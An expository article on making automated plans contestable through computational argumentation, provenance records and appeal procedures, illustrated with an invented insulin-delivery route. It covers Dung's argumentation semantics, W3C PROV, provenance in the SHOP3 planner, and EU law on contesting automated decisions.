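# Making automated plans contestable with computational argumentation and provenance records

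## Plans, arguments and provenance: the basic concepts

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding courses of action. A planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions meant to reach the goal from that situation. A robot, factory or delivery service can then carry out the sequence.

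People affected by an automated plan usually see only its sequence of actions. They cannot tell which facts the planner took for granted, where those facts came from, or which rule excluded the alternative they would have preferred. Computational argumentation represents the reasons for and against a conclusion as arguments that attack one another, and computes which arguments can be accepted. Provenance records identify the sources, processing steps and responsible parties behind a piece of data. Used together, they could make a plan contestable by helping people find out what to object to and allowing a good objection to change the plan.

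### An invented example

We use one invented example throughout. A van must bring insulin to a clinic by 12:00. Work starts at 10:30 and loading takes 10 minutes, so the van can leave the depot at 10:40. The bridge route takes 40 minutes, so the van would arrive at 11:20. The highway route takes 70 minutes, so the van would arrive at 11:50. Both routes meet the deadline, the bridge with 40 minutes to spare and the highway with 10.

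Three of the facts used in these calculations have a known source and a confidence value, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how reliable the fact is.

| Fact | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is open | A map, three days old | 0.6 |
| The highway is open | A traffic sensor | 0.9 |
| The depot has insulin in stock | The depot record | 0.95 |

The planner picks the bridge. A resident then reports that the bridge is closed.

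### States, actions and valid plans

A state describes the world at one moment, as the set of statements that are true in it. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, the statements that it makes true or false. Mahesar and Parsons (2021), in *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning*, write the definitions out in the style of PDDL, the most widely used notation for planning problems. If the preconditions of action a hold in state s, the next state is

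γ(s, a) = (s − delete(a)) ∪ add(a)

where delete(a) contains the statements that the action makes false and add(a) those that it makes true. If the preconditions do not hold, γ(s, a) is undefined and the action cannot go ahead. A goal is a set of statements that should hold at the end. A plan is valid when its first action is executable in the initial state, every later action is executable in the state that its predecessor leaves behind, and the final state satisfies the goals.

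In the initial state of the delivery, the van is at the depot, insulin is in stock there, the bridge and the highway are open, and the clock reads 10:30. (The simplest planning formalisms do not represent time, but a modeller can include the clock in the state and have each action advance it.) Loading requires the van and the insulin to be at the depot, puts the insulin in the van, and moves the clock to 10:40. Driving over the bridge requires the bridge to be open and puts the van and its load at the clinic at 11:20. The goal is to have insulin at the clinic by 12:00, so the two-step plan is valid. The highway plan is also valid by the same check.

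The planning model consists of the initial state, the actions with their preconditions and effects, and the goals. The planner takes all of this as given, and a plan's validity is always relative to it. Some programs check plans independently of the planner, such as the validator VAL, which *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) recommends as a component of explanation. VAL can identify an action whose precondition fails, but it checks the precondition against the planning model. If the bridge closed yesterday and the model still lists it as open, the plan to cross it remains valid even though a barrier will stop the van.

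Classical planning, the simplest and best-studied kind, makes this problem easy to overlook. It assumes that the world changes only when the actor does something, that every action has one certain outcome, and that the actor always knows the current state. Under those assumptions facts do not become outdated, so a three-day-old map entry counts for as much as a sensor reading taken this minute. *Deterministic State-Transition Systems* (Ghallab, Nau and colleagues, 2025) defends such models on the fair ground that they are relatively easy to build and use. A richer formalism, with probabilities or outside events, would still have to start from some description of the world, and somebody could object to that too.

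The resident is challenging one statement of the initial state, not the planner's search. If the report is right, that statement is false, and correcting it makes the bridge plan fail at its second step while the highway plan stays valid.

### Tasks and subtasks

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning starts from a task instead of searching for a path to a goal state. It repeatedly breaks the task into smaller ones until only primitive tasks remain, which are actions that someone can carry out directly. Methods specify how to break a task down. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) uses the formal definition from Ghallab and colleagues, in which a method has a head (its name and parameters), the task it serves, its preconditions, and a sequence of subtasks, which may be empty. A planning problem consists of a domain (the actions and methods), an initial state,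 and the tasks to accomplish.

*Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (Friedman, Goldman and colleagues, 2020) describes how one such planner, SHOP3, works. For each task, it chooses an applicable method, fills in the details and moves on to the subtasks. If the constraints on the subtasks make the plan infeasible, it backtracks and tries another method. Its predecessor, SHOP2, has been used in air operations, cyber security and the planning of synthetic biology experiments.

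For the van, the top task would be "deliver insulin to the clinic", with one method per route. Each method has two subtasks, load and drive, and the bridge method has the precondition that the bridge is open.

The hierarchy helps a critic of the plan because it shows the purpose of each step. For example, the van is loading because it is delivering. The hierarchy also adds something to criticise, namely the HTN methods used to build it. Fox and colleagues cite the planning researcher McDermott's maxim that domain models should contain "axioms, not advice", meaning that they should describe what an actor can do, not how to go about it. They add that not everyone in the field follows this maxim. HTN methods are advice, and they limit which plans the planner can consider. If nobody wrote a method for sending the insulin by motorcycle courier, the planner will never propose a courier, however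 well one would work, and a critic won't be able to tell from the plan that the option was missing.

### Arguments that attack arguments

When the resident contradicts the map, someone has to decide what that means for the plan. Most computational work on such disputes now builds on the theory in Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). His argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation that specifies which argument attacks which. It can be drawn as a graph, with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows. Dung leaves open what an argument consists of.

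A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. The set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. Dung calls such an argument "acceptable with respect to" the set. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, which means someone could hold that position without contradiction and answer every attack on it.

The grounded extension is the most cautious choice among such positions. To build it, one accepts every argument that has no attacker, then adds every argument that the accepted ones defend, and repeats this second step until there is nothing new to add. In Dung's notation, F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends, and the grounded extension is the least fixed point of F, the smallest set S for which F(S) = S.

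Suppose that C attacks B and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so C comes in at once:

F(∅) = {C}

C attacks B, which is the only attacker of A. So C defends A, and A comes in as well:

F({C}) = {A, C}

Another round yields {A, C} again, so the procedure stops and the grounded extension is {A, C}. Without C, B has no attacker and is accepted in the first round, while A has an attacker and no defender. The grounded extension is then {B}.

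If A is the case for the bridge and B is the resident's report, the example shows why the formalism suits plans under challenge. A new argument can overturn an accepted conclusion, and a further argument can restore it. Whether anyone can produce an argument C against the resident's report depends on evidence, which the formalism does not supply.

*Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, a handbook chapter by Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, uses the same chain with the letters in the opposite order. It also describes an equivalent way of writing the result, which labels every argument in, out or undecided. The third label matters when two arguments attack each other. Dung's example is Richard Nixon, who as a Quaker should be a pacifist and as a Republican should not. Each argument forms an admissible set by itself, since it attacks its attacker. But the grounded extension is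 empty, so both arguments are labelled undecided.

Dung opens his paper with an example of the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. Two people from countries at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first complains that the second's government does not recognise his own, and the second replies that the non-recognition is mutual. At this point the two arguments attack each other, as in the Nixon example. The first speaker then adds that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. This last argument has no attacker and defeats the reply, so the grounded extension now contains both of the first speaker's arguments.

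The grounded extension is useful for disputes about plans because every framework has exactly one, so two parties who agree on the arguments and the attacks must get the same result. A preferred extension, which is an admissible set not contained in any larger admissible set, also always exists, but a framework may have several, and then someone has to choose among them.

The drawback of this caution is that an accepted argument becomes undecided as soon as someone adds a counterargument that it can only attack in return. A bare denial could therefore suspend a good plan unless challengers must give grounds. The result also depends on the direction of the attacks. If only B attacks A, the result is {B}, but if A also attacks B, the result is empty. Dung's theory does not determine which of these graphs is correct for a disagreement between a resident and a map. Baroni and colleagues warn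 against treating abstract argumentation as sufficient because it leaves out the origin and structure of the arguments.

The retrospective article *On the acceptability of arguments … 25 years later* separates acceptance from belief, since a person may think a supreme court's ruling is mistaken and still accept it. An argument accepted as part of the grounded extension has survived the objections raised so far, but its conclusion may still be false.

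### Where the facts come from

The age of a map belongs in a provenance record, because a framework of bare arguments has no place for it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which issues technical standards for the web, has a general model for such records called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines provenance, in essence, as a record of who and what was involved in producing or influencing a piece of data or an object.

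PROV has three basic classes. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, and it may be physical, digital or conceptual. The map, the depot record and the belief that the bridge is open are all entities. An activity, such as a run of the planner, occurs over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. People, organisations and running software can all be agents.

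Seven core relations connect the three classes. For the delivery they might look like this.

| Relation | Connects | In the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| used | activity → entity | planning run → belief that the bridge is open |
| wasGeneratedBy | entity → activity | plan → planning run |
| wasInformedBy | activity → activity | planning run → reading of the traffic sensor |
| wasDerivedFrom | entity → entity | belief that the bridge is open → three-day-old map |
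| wasAttributedTo | entity → agent | depot record → depot |
| wasAssociatedWith | activity → agent | planning run → planner |
| actedOnBehalfOf | agent → agent | planner → organisation that runs the van |

The relations lead from the plan to the planning run, then to the belief about the bridge, and then to a three-day-old map, so the resident has something specific to object to.

Derivation is the subtle relation, because what an activity generates need not derive from everything the activity used. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint and generated the picture, yet one would not normally say that the picture derives from the paint. Similarly, in the van example, the planner had the highway reading among its inputs, but the bridge plan would be just as valid without it. A log of everything the planner read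 would therefore overstate what the plan depends on, and a challenger could waste time disputing a sensor that made no difference. PROV does not specify when a derivation exists, so whoever builds the record has to decide.

Plans fit this scheme a little awkwardly. The relations have past-tense names because PROV describes what has happened, whereas the van has not left yet. W3C defines a plan as a kind of entity, a set of steps that agents intend to take towards some goal, so a plan can have its own provenance. Friedman and colleagues also record the planned steps as activities, noting that they may never take place. The core of PROV has no field for confidence values, so Friedman and colleagues took theirs from a separate vocabulary named DIVE.

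The map can be wrong even when the provenance record is complete. The record lets people judge how good a source is, but it contains no rule for deciding whether to believe the map or the resident. Argumentation has such rules but no record of the sources, which is the main reason to use both.

### Explaining a plan and contesting it

Research on explainable planning starts from the questions that users ask. Fox and colleagues list six, including why the planner chose an action, why it did not choose another, and why replanning is now necessary. If asked "Why not the highway?", a planner could reply that the insulin would arrive at 11:50 by the highway and at 11:20 by the bridge. This answer is clear and, according to the planning model, correct, but it does not help a resident who has just seen the barrier. Fox and colleagues understand a request for explanation as an attempt to obtain knowledge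 that the questioner lacks and believes the system has, whereas here the resident has knowledge that the system lacks.

Contestability is about this second situation. A system is contestable if it explains its decision, accepts challenges, and can change the decision when a challenge succeeds. A challenge is an objection to a plan, or to what the plan is based on, together with the grounds for it, and may come from a person or another system. Redress is the change to the plan or the planning model that follows a successful challenge. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, observe that requirements for explainable systems do not normally include redress, so nobody is obliged to correct the system once an explanation has exposed a fault. They find the same gap in counterfactual explanations, which tell people what they could change about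 their own case to get a different outcome but ignore the possibility that the decision was wrong, for instance because the data were incorrect or incomplete.

Mahesar and Parsons accept the argument for a plan only if the planning model supports none of the objections to it. This rule would catch a faulty planner and reject objections that rest on a misreading of the plan. It would also reject the resident's objection, because the model lists the bridge as open. The rule is sensible for explaining plans, which is what Mahesar and Parsons set out to do, but a contestable planner has to allow some objections to the model itself.

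### History

Dung introduced his frameworks in 1995 as an account of how people argue, and showed that several existing formalisms for reasoning with incomplete information were special cases of them. PROV came out of work on data and the web. According to Dublin Core, the metadata organisation, a W3C incubator group collected use cases and requirements in 2009 and 2010, W3C chartered a working group in 2011, and the group published twelve documents on 30 April 2013, four of them as formal Recommendations. Fox and colleagues presented explainable planning under that name in 2017. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (2020) reported that the subject had its own workshop at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still cites the 2017 paper when it introduces the topic. Friedman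 and colleagues applied PROV to the output of a planner in 2020. Leofante and colleagues argued for argumentation as the basis of contestable AI in a 2024 position paper that covers automated decisions in general. They concede that, although argumentation researchers have solved several of the individual problems, combining the solutions into a complete contestable system will take considerable engineering.

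## Deciding who may challenge what

An organisation that wants its plans to be contestable must decide which objections it will hear, and from whom. Leofante and colleagues describe in general terms what each side needs. The automated decision system needs an explanation method E, a redress method R and a model M, which computes an output y = M(x) from an input x. The challenger, a person or another automated system, needs a method G for generating grounds for a challenge. The two sides must also be able to interact (I), in ordinary language or through a formal protocol.

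The resident at the closed bridge already has grounds for a challenge, having seen the barrier. If the delivery service has no phone line or web form for such reports, there is no interaction and the van drives to the barrier anyway. If a dispatcher takes the call but cannot change the planner's data, the resident has no redress.

### Output, reasoning or model

Leofante and colleagues distinguish three settings, in which a challenge concerns (A) the output for a particular input, (B) how the model arrived at that output, or (C) the model as a whole. In their example, a bank has three rules. Applicants who have a job and have taken no career breaks count as continuously employed, continuously employed applicants get a loan, and all others do not. The bank therefore refuses a loan to an applicant who has a job but has taken a career break. In setting A, this applicant objects to the refusal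 itself. In setting B, the applicant objects to how the bank applied the rules, for instance to the inference that one career break means they were not continuously employed. In setting C, a bank manager or regulator objects to a rule as it applies to all applicants, perhaps because it defines continuous employment too strictly.

For planning, let x be the initial state and the goals, M the planner with its action descriptions and HTN methods, and y the plan. (M overlaps with the planning model, but the planning model also contains x.) Suppose the planner ranks valid plans by arrival time. A clinic is in setting A if it asks the service not to send its insulin over the bridge, and in setting B if it objects that the planner ranked the bridge route first to save 30 minutes that nobody needs. An auditor who objects that the planner always ranks routes by arrival time, and never by the reliability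 of the facts behind them, is in setting C.

The resident's objection fits none of these settings because it concerns x. Leofante and colleagues set such objections aside in a footnote as trivial because they require no change to M. Correcting one fact and planning again is easy, but the error can return the next time a plan is made. Friedman and colleagues explain that a separate component generally assembles the planning problem from user input and outside sources such as a map database. If that component reads an old map today, it will probably read the same map tomorrow. Objections to facts are also the ones outsiders are best placed to make, since they can see the bridge but not the planner.

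How much explanation a challenger needs depends on the setting. In setting A an applicant can contest a refusal without knowing the reason for it, although knowing helps. For example, an applicant who learns that the career break was decisive can show that an employer encouraged it for training. Challenges in settings B and C require some view of the model's internals. A parent given a list of influential inputs would learn that career breaks counted against them, but would need to see the rules to discover, and object to, the bank's treatment of parental leave as an interruption of employment. In setting C the explanation has to cover the model's behaviour in general. It should also be faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's true reasoning. Otherwise the parties may repair something that played no part in the decision.

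Planners have an advantage here over neural networks because their action descriptions and methods are already readable rules. Leofante and colleagues hold that a model is its own explanation if people can interpret it directly. That may help an engineer more than a clinic manager, who could make little sense of several hundred action descriptions. The descriptions also don't show why the search returned one valid plan rather than another.

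### What can be wrong with a plan

The part of the plan in dispute determines who could object and what would settle the objection. The table covers the main parts, using invented details for the delivery.

| Element | In the delivery | Who could know | Grounds that count | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact in the initial state | The map shows the bridge as open, but a barrier blocks it | Residents, drivers, the road authority | A dated observation, such as a photograph of the barrier | Correct the fact and plan again: the van takes the highway and arrives at 11:50 |
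| An action's preconditions or effects | The model allows 10 minutes for loading, but packing insulin in a cool box takes 25 | Depot staff | Loading times from earlier deliveries | Correct the action for every plan that uses it: by the bridge, the van arrives at 11:35 |
| A goal | The deadline is 12:00, but a patient needs a dose at 11:30 | The clinic, the patient | The patient's treatment schedule | Move the deadline to 11:30, which only the bridge route meets |
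| A norm or preference | The planner favours the earlier arrival, the clinic the route with better evidence | The clinic, or whoever issued a relevant rule | A written rule, or a priority stated by someone entitled to set it | Change the ranking, so that the highway (confidence 0.9) comes before the bridge (0.6) |
| The neglect of an alternative | Nobody modelled a motorcycle courier | Courier firms, dispatchers | A specific alternative, with evidence that it would work | Add the courier to the planning model and compare the plans |
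| The way the plan was made | The planner used a three-day-old map although a newer one existed | Auditors, software engineers | The provenance record, and the procedure that staff should have followed | Update the map before each run and recheck other plans that rely on the old one |

The table applies each correction separately, leaving the rest of the planning model unchanged. If the bridge is closed and loading also takes 25 minutes, the van leaves at 10:55 and reaches the clinic by the highway at 12:05, five minutes late. Both objections are justified, and together they leave no valid plan. Redress then has to go beyond what either challenger asked for and involve the courier or the deadline.

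Different challenges also need different kinds of grounds. A photograph can prove that the bridge is closed, but not that the clinic should prefer reliability to speed. To challenge a goal or preference, a person needs authority or the support of someone who has it. These disputes, and disputes about missing alternatives, need their own methods.

Existing provenance tools support some entries in the table better than others. Friedman and colleagues built a system that catalogues the actors in a plan, its information sources, and the classes of information and action it involves. A user can remove any of these and see what loses support, which suits objections to facts. For actions and methods, the system traces a planning decision back to the relevant definition in the planning model, but not to the person who wrote it. Friedman and colleagues expect that adding this link would be relatively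 simple, because developers typically keep such definitions under version control. Without it, depot staff could find the wrong loading time but couldn't tell which colleague had entered it.

### Appeals as dialogues

Someone who knows that a plan is wrong may still have no right to have it changed. Under many of the proposals that Leofante and colleagues review, the people subject to a decision could contest it, if necessary through a representative or as a group. Some proposals would also let professionals, subject experts and regulators contest it.

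*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual proposal without experiments, assigns three roles. Beneficiaries, the individuals an algorithm directly affects, may appeal. Representatives, who are responsible for modifying the algorithm, must answer the appeal. Third parties have authority to audit. An appeal may lead to a local change in the algorithm, and an audit may lead to a global one.

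In the delivery example, the clinic's patients would be the beneficiaries, with the clinic acting for them. The delivery service would be the representative, and the third party would perhaps be a health inspectorate. The resident has none of these roles, even though only the resident has seen the barrier. The clinic could use the resident's photograph in its own appeal, but only if somebody passes it on in time. A delivery service would do better to accept evidence from anyone, even if it reserves appeals for those affected.

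Dignum and colleagues want the representative to justify a decision as well as explain it. An explanation describes how the decision came about, while a justification shows that it is acceptable under norms such as laws or an institution's policy. A bank may explain that it refused a loan because of the applicant's age, but under anti-discrimination law that does not justify the refusal. The bank would have to show how the decision follows its policy, such as a rule that loans must end before the applicant retires. Similarly, the delivery service can explain that it chose the bridge route because it gets there earlier. But if the plan relied on road data more than a day old, and the service has a rule against using such data for medical deliveries, the plan is not justified.

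An appeal may dispute the input, the algorithm or the output. Because the input itself can be disputed, the resident's evidence has a place here that it lacks in the three settings of Leofante and colleagues. Dignum and colleagues list seven types of argument that the parties may use. Arguments can appeal to values ("The decision is not fair") or to norms, or they can point to a factual error, such as a map that shows the bridge as open. An instantiation error means that the institution chose the wrong norm or implemented it incorrectly, for instance by applying the rules for parcels to medicines. A misplaced "counts-as" means that something was classified wrongly. Dignum and colleagues give the example of an institution that treats someone's adult children as dependants, and a planner would make a similar mistake if it counted insulin left at the clinic's locked gate as delivered. Arguments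 from similarity cite a similar case that the institution decided differently. A counterexample refutes the claim that there was only one way to do something. If the service claims that only the bridge would get the van there by noon, the highway is a counterexample.

Dignum and colleagues call the list illustrative. Automated arbitration would need a strict list of admissible arguments and evidence, and they accept that people might contest that list.

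The appeal is a dialogue in which the representative and the beneficiary take turns adding arguments, each with a premise and a conclusion. A supposition argument merely asserts its conclusion. The opponent can dispute it by asserting the opposite, which amounts to asking why. An association argument derives its conclusion from premises. The opponent can answer it with a stronger argument for a conflicting conclusion or attack a premise, since each premise starts out as a supposition. A perception argument rests on the system's inputs, such as an identity card showing the applicant's age. Suppositions are generally the weakest arguments and perceptions the strongest, and the rest of the ranking depends on the context.

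Each turn must change whether the arguments presented so far support the decision. The appeal succeeds if the representative can no longer restore support for the decision, and fails if the beneficiary can no longer remove it.

In the delivery example, the service opens by supposing that the van should take the bridge, and the clinic supposes the opposite. The service replies that the bridge route gets the insulin there at 11:20, on the premise that the bridge is open. The clinic denies the premise. The service then cites the map, which is a perception argument because the planner used the map as an input. The clinic responds with the resident's photograph.

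The photograph was not an input, so the general ranking gives it no special strength. Dignum and colleagues allow a party to dispute a perception argument when the input contains a factual error, but the relative strength of the arguments still determines who wins. The appeal succeeds if the rules rank a photograph from this morning above a three-day-old map, but if they rank the planner's inputs above anything a beneficiary submits, it fails and the van drives to a closed bridge. The people who set the ranking therefore largely decide such cases in advance, although Dignum and colleagues note that the parties could dispute the ranking too.

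This procedure allows unsupported objections, whereas Leofante and colleagues consider a challenge acceptable only if it comes with grounds. The clinic may open with a bare denial, which the service can defeat by producing evidence. Producing it takes little effort for one delivery, but a company that makes thousands of plans a day might want to require grounds at the start.

A larger difference is that Dignum and colleagues assume the algorithm is a black box, observable only through its inputs and outputs, even to the organisation that uses it. Their framework therefore applies to any algorithm, including one whose owner will not reveal how it works. It also allows the service to defend the bridge route with any argument that satisfies its policy, even one that played no part in the planner's choice. A patient waiting for insulin may not mind this if the plan is acceptable.

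Someone who sees only inputs and plans can show that the bridge plan was wrong, but may not be able to tell whether the cause was a faulty method, the ranking of routes or the map software. Even after a successful appeal, the service might correct this delivery and leave the cause in place. There is little reason to accept this limitation with a conventional planner, because its owner can read the planning model. If a company keeps its planner secret, or the planner is a large neural network, an appeal based on inputs and outputs may be the best a challenger can get.

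### What EU law requires

In the European Union, the right to contest an automated decision comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Where the law allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Dignum and colleagues point out that the GDPR does not set out a procedure for contesting a decision, or specify whether the system or the organisation that deploys it should provide the justification.

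In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in an automated decision. An Austrian court had earlier found that the company Dun & Bradstreet failed to give a customer "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The organisation's explanation must be concise and intelligible, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Inside Privacy's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision-Making and Trade Secrets* reports that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that the person needs this explanation to contest the decision, and that the court recognised a need to balance access against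 trade secrets.

Handing over the planner's input files or its search log would not meet this standard. Nor would a justification made up afterwards, since the organisation has to describe what it actually applied. In one respect the court asks for less than Leofante and colleagues do. According to Inside Privacy, in cases of profiling it may be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation can leave a faulty rule undetected.

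The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for the sensitive uses listed in its Annex III, such as employment and education, and systems in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

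| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view and to contest the decision | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems log events automatically | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People can oversee high-risk systems effectively | The same dates |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers keep the logs; deployers assign people to oversight | The same dates |
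| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers explain certain individual decisions | 2 August 2026 |

A provenance record shows which facts a plan depended on, but a log of events may show only when the planner ran and who approved the result. Article 14 is closer to redress because effective oversight includes the ability to override a system's output, but it gives that ability to the overseer, not the affected person.

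Article 86 gives affected persons a right to an explanation, but no right to contest the decision or have it corrected. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system under Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 86*, the person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, this right, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, also covers decisions with a human in the loop.

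The Omnibus left the date of Article 86 unchanged but postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Those rules do not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act covers operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

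Article 22 of the GDPR could still change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a wider package of digital reforms. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) described these amendments as under negotiation. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital-rights organisation EDRi, a draft compromise among member states dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22.

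### Plans outside these rights

If a dispatcher studies the planner's proposal and makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply, because the decision is not solely automated. A routine signature may not be enough to avoid Article 22. The ruling discussed in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a lender draws strongly on it. A plan that dispatchers almost always approve unread might likewise count as the decision, but that case concerned credit, and the analogy is untested for planning.

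Plans with no significant effect on any individual fall outside both Article 22 and Article 86, as do many plans that matter a great deal to people but do not concern them as individuals. The van's route involves no patient's personal data, so the GDPR gives the patients no right to contest it. The route planner also does not appear to be high-risk under the AI Act. According to the Omnibus, systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency do not fulfil a safety function. Medical devices remain subject to the high-risk rules, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) confirms, but a program that routes a van is not a medical device merely because the van carries insulin. Article 86 also excludes critical infrastructure systems, which include safety components used in managing road traffic.

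A planner can fall under the Act even if it contains no machine learning, because the Omnibus adds a list of types of AI system for the bodies that assess conformity, and the list includes symbolic AI and systems based on search and optimisation. The planner's use matters more than its technology. If the same delivery service had a planner assign shifts to drivers based on their past behaviour, it would be processing personal data in an area that Annex III covers, and a driver who lost work as a result could have rights under both laws.

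In the insulin example, a right to challenge the route would have to come from the clinic's contract with the delivery service or from the service's own rules. Either could also give that right to the resident, who is not the subject of any decision and would have no claim under Article 22 or Article 86 even if the planner were high-risk.

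## Recording what a plan depends on

If the delivery service accepts the resident's report, a dispatcher has to find out which parts of the plan relied on the bridge being open, and whether anything else supports them. This is slow for a plan with hundreds of steps unless the planner recorded what it relied on. Friedman and colleagues modified the hierarchical planner SHOP3 to keep such a record. In 2020, they believed they were the first to use provenance to explain automated plans.

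### What the planner logs

While it plans, the modified SHOP3 logs causal links, which connect a step to whatever made its preconditions true, often an earlier step. The van can deliver insulin to the clinic only because someone loaded it at the depot, so a link leads from the delivery back to the loading. SHOP3 also logs which definition in the planning model produced each decision and, where a precondition already held in the initial state, which source supplied that fact.

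The team had already built the causal links for plan repair, where they help find the smallest part of a plan that a change has damaged. Recording sources was harder, because the planner receives only the statement that the bridge is open. The software that assembles the planning problem has to attach the map's name and date to that statement. If it leaves them out, SHOP3 cannot recover them, and the dispatcher can see that the plan needs the bridge to be open but not which map that information came from or how old the map is.

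SHOP3 derives some facts using a theorem prover in the style of the programming language Prolog, which applies rules to known facts. Suppose a rule makes a road usable if it is open and the van weighs less than three tonnes. The map does not list the bridge as usable, so the log has to trace that fact through the rule to the map and the van's weight. Friedman and colleagues trace derived facts to their sources this way. They do not trace the rules themselves, though they call that extension trivial. Without it, a challenger could trace the plan to its sources, find them all correct, and miss that the rule is wrong because the real weight limit is two tonnes.

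The team claims that provenance makes plans easier to interpret without slowing the planner or complicating its search, but supports this with a demonstration rather than timings. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. It compares two repair programs on three standard planning domains: SHOPFixer, which uses SHOP3's causal links, and IPyHOPPER, which does no causal-link analysis and instead simulates the rest of the plan when something goes wrong. The links helped on larger problems because they narrowed the search, but IPyHOPPER could be faster on smaller ones because it had little overhead. The experiment measured repair, so the overhead of logging during planning remains unknown.

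### From the log to a provenance graph

The next step is to translate the log into PROV so that general provenance software can process it. Friedman and colleagues map the parts of a plan to PROV as follows.

| Part of the plan | PROV class | In the delivery | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned task | Activity | Driving over the bridge | used → the belief that the bridge is open |
| Actor | Agent | The van with its driver | the task wasAssociatedWith the actor |
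| Belief | Entity | The insulin is at the clinic | wasGeneratedBy → the drive |
| Information source | Entity | The three-day-old map | the belief about the bridge wasDerivedFrom the map |

In the team's example, the goal is to send a high-resolution picture of a location named objective1. The plan contains two ways to get the picture, one with an aircraft and one with a ground rover. The resulting graph runs from an elevation map and a terrain map on the left, through beliefs and planned tasks, to the goal on the right. A user who hovers over a task sees everything it relies on and everything that relies on it, while the rest of the graph fades.

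### Environments

The graph shows how elements are connected, but a challenger usually wants to know whether the plan would still hold without a particular element. To answer this, the system computes each element's environment, which lists the alternative sets of sources and assumptions that are each enough to support the element. The idea comes from truth maintenance systems, programs that store the reasons for each belief so that they can detect contradictions and work out what a belief depends on.

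Computing environments takes three rules. A source with no inputs of its own supports itself, so E(map) = {{map}}. If an element m needs inputs a and b together, the program combines every set for a with every set for b:

E(m) = {S ∪ T : S ∈ E(a), T ∈ E(b)}

If either input would do, it pools the two lists:

E(m) = E(a) ∪ E(b)

The bridge plan needs an open bridge and insulin in stock. Ignoring facts without a recorded source, such as the van's position, this gives

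E(delivery) = {{map, depot record}}

If the planner also records the highway as a contingency, the delivery has two sets:

E(delivery) = {{map, depot record}, {sensor, depot record}}

Friedman and colleagues compute all environments in one backward pass through the graph. The program can then look up what an element needs in constant time. They expect the algorithms to scale easily to larger data, but the lists of environments can grow quickly. A step that needs ten facts, each available from two independent sources, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments.

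Environments can also contain assumptions that people wouldn't usually think of as sources. For example, using a GPS sensor's reading as a rover's position assumes that the sensor is still attached to the rover. Similarly, the depot record supports the plan only if the insulin it lists is the type the clinic ordered. Once someone records such an assumption, a challenger can dispute it like any other element.

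### Striking out a source

To test what happens without certain elements, the program removes every set that contains any of them. If N is the set of elements to remove, the formula for this contraction is

E(m)/N = {S ∈ E(m) : N ∩ S = ∅}

If the record contains only the bridge route, removing the map leaves no sets, because the map belongs to the only one. If the record also contains the highway as a contingency, removing the map leaves one set, {sensor, depot record}. Removing the depot record leaves no sets in either case, because both routes need insulin to deliver. If the record also lists actors, removing the van has the same effect.

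An empty result means only that no support remains once everything in N is removed together. Friedman and colleagues explain it as meaning that at least one element of N is necessary, which is right when N has one element but can be wrong when it has more. Take the statement that at least one route to the clinic is open, with E = {{map}, {sensor}}. If N = {map, sensor}, both sets disappear and the result is empty, yet neither source is necessary, because each supports the statement without the other. To find out whether the map is necessary, one has to remove it alone. Otherwise, someone could wrongly conclude that discrediting the map is enough to leave the whole delivery without support.

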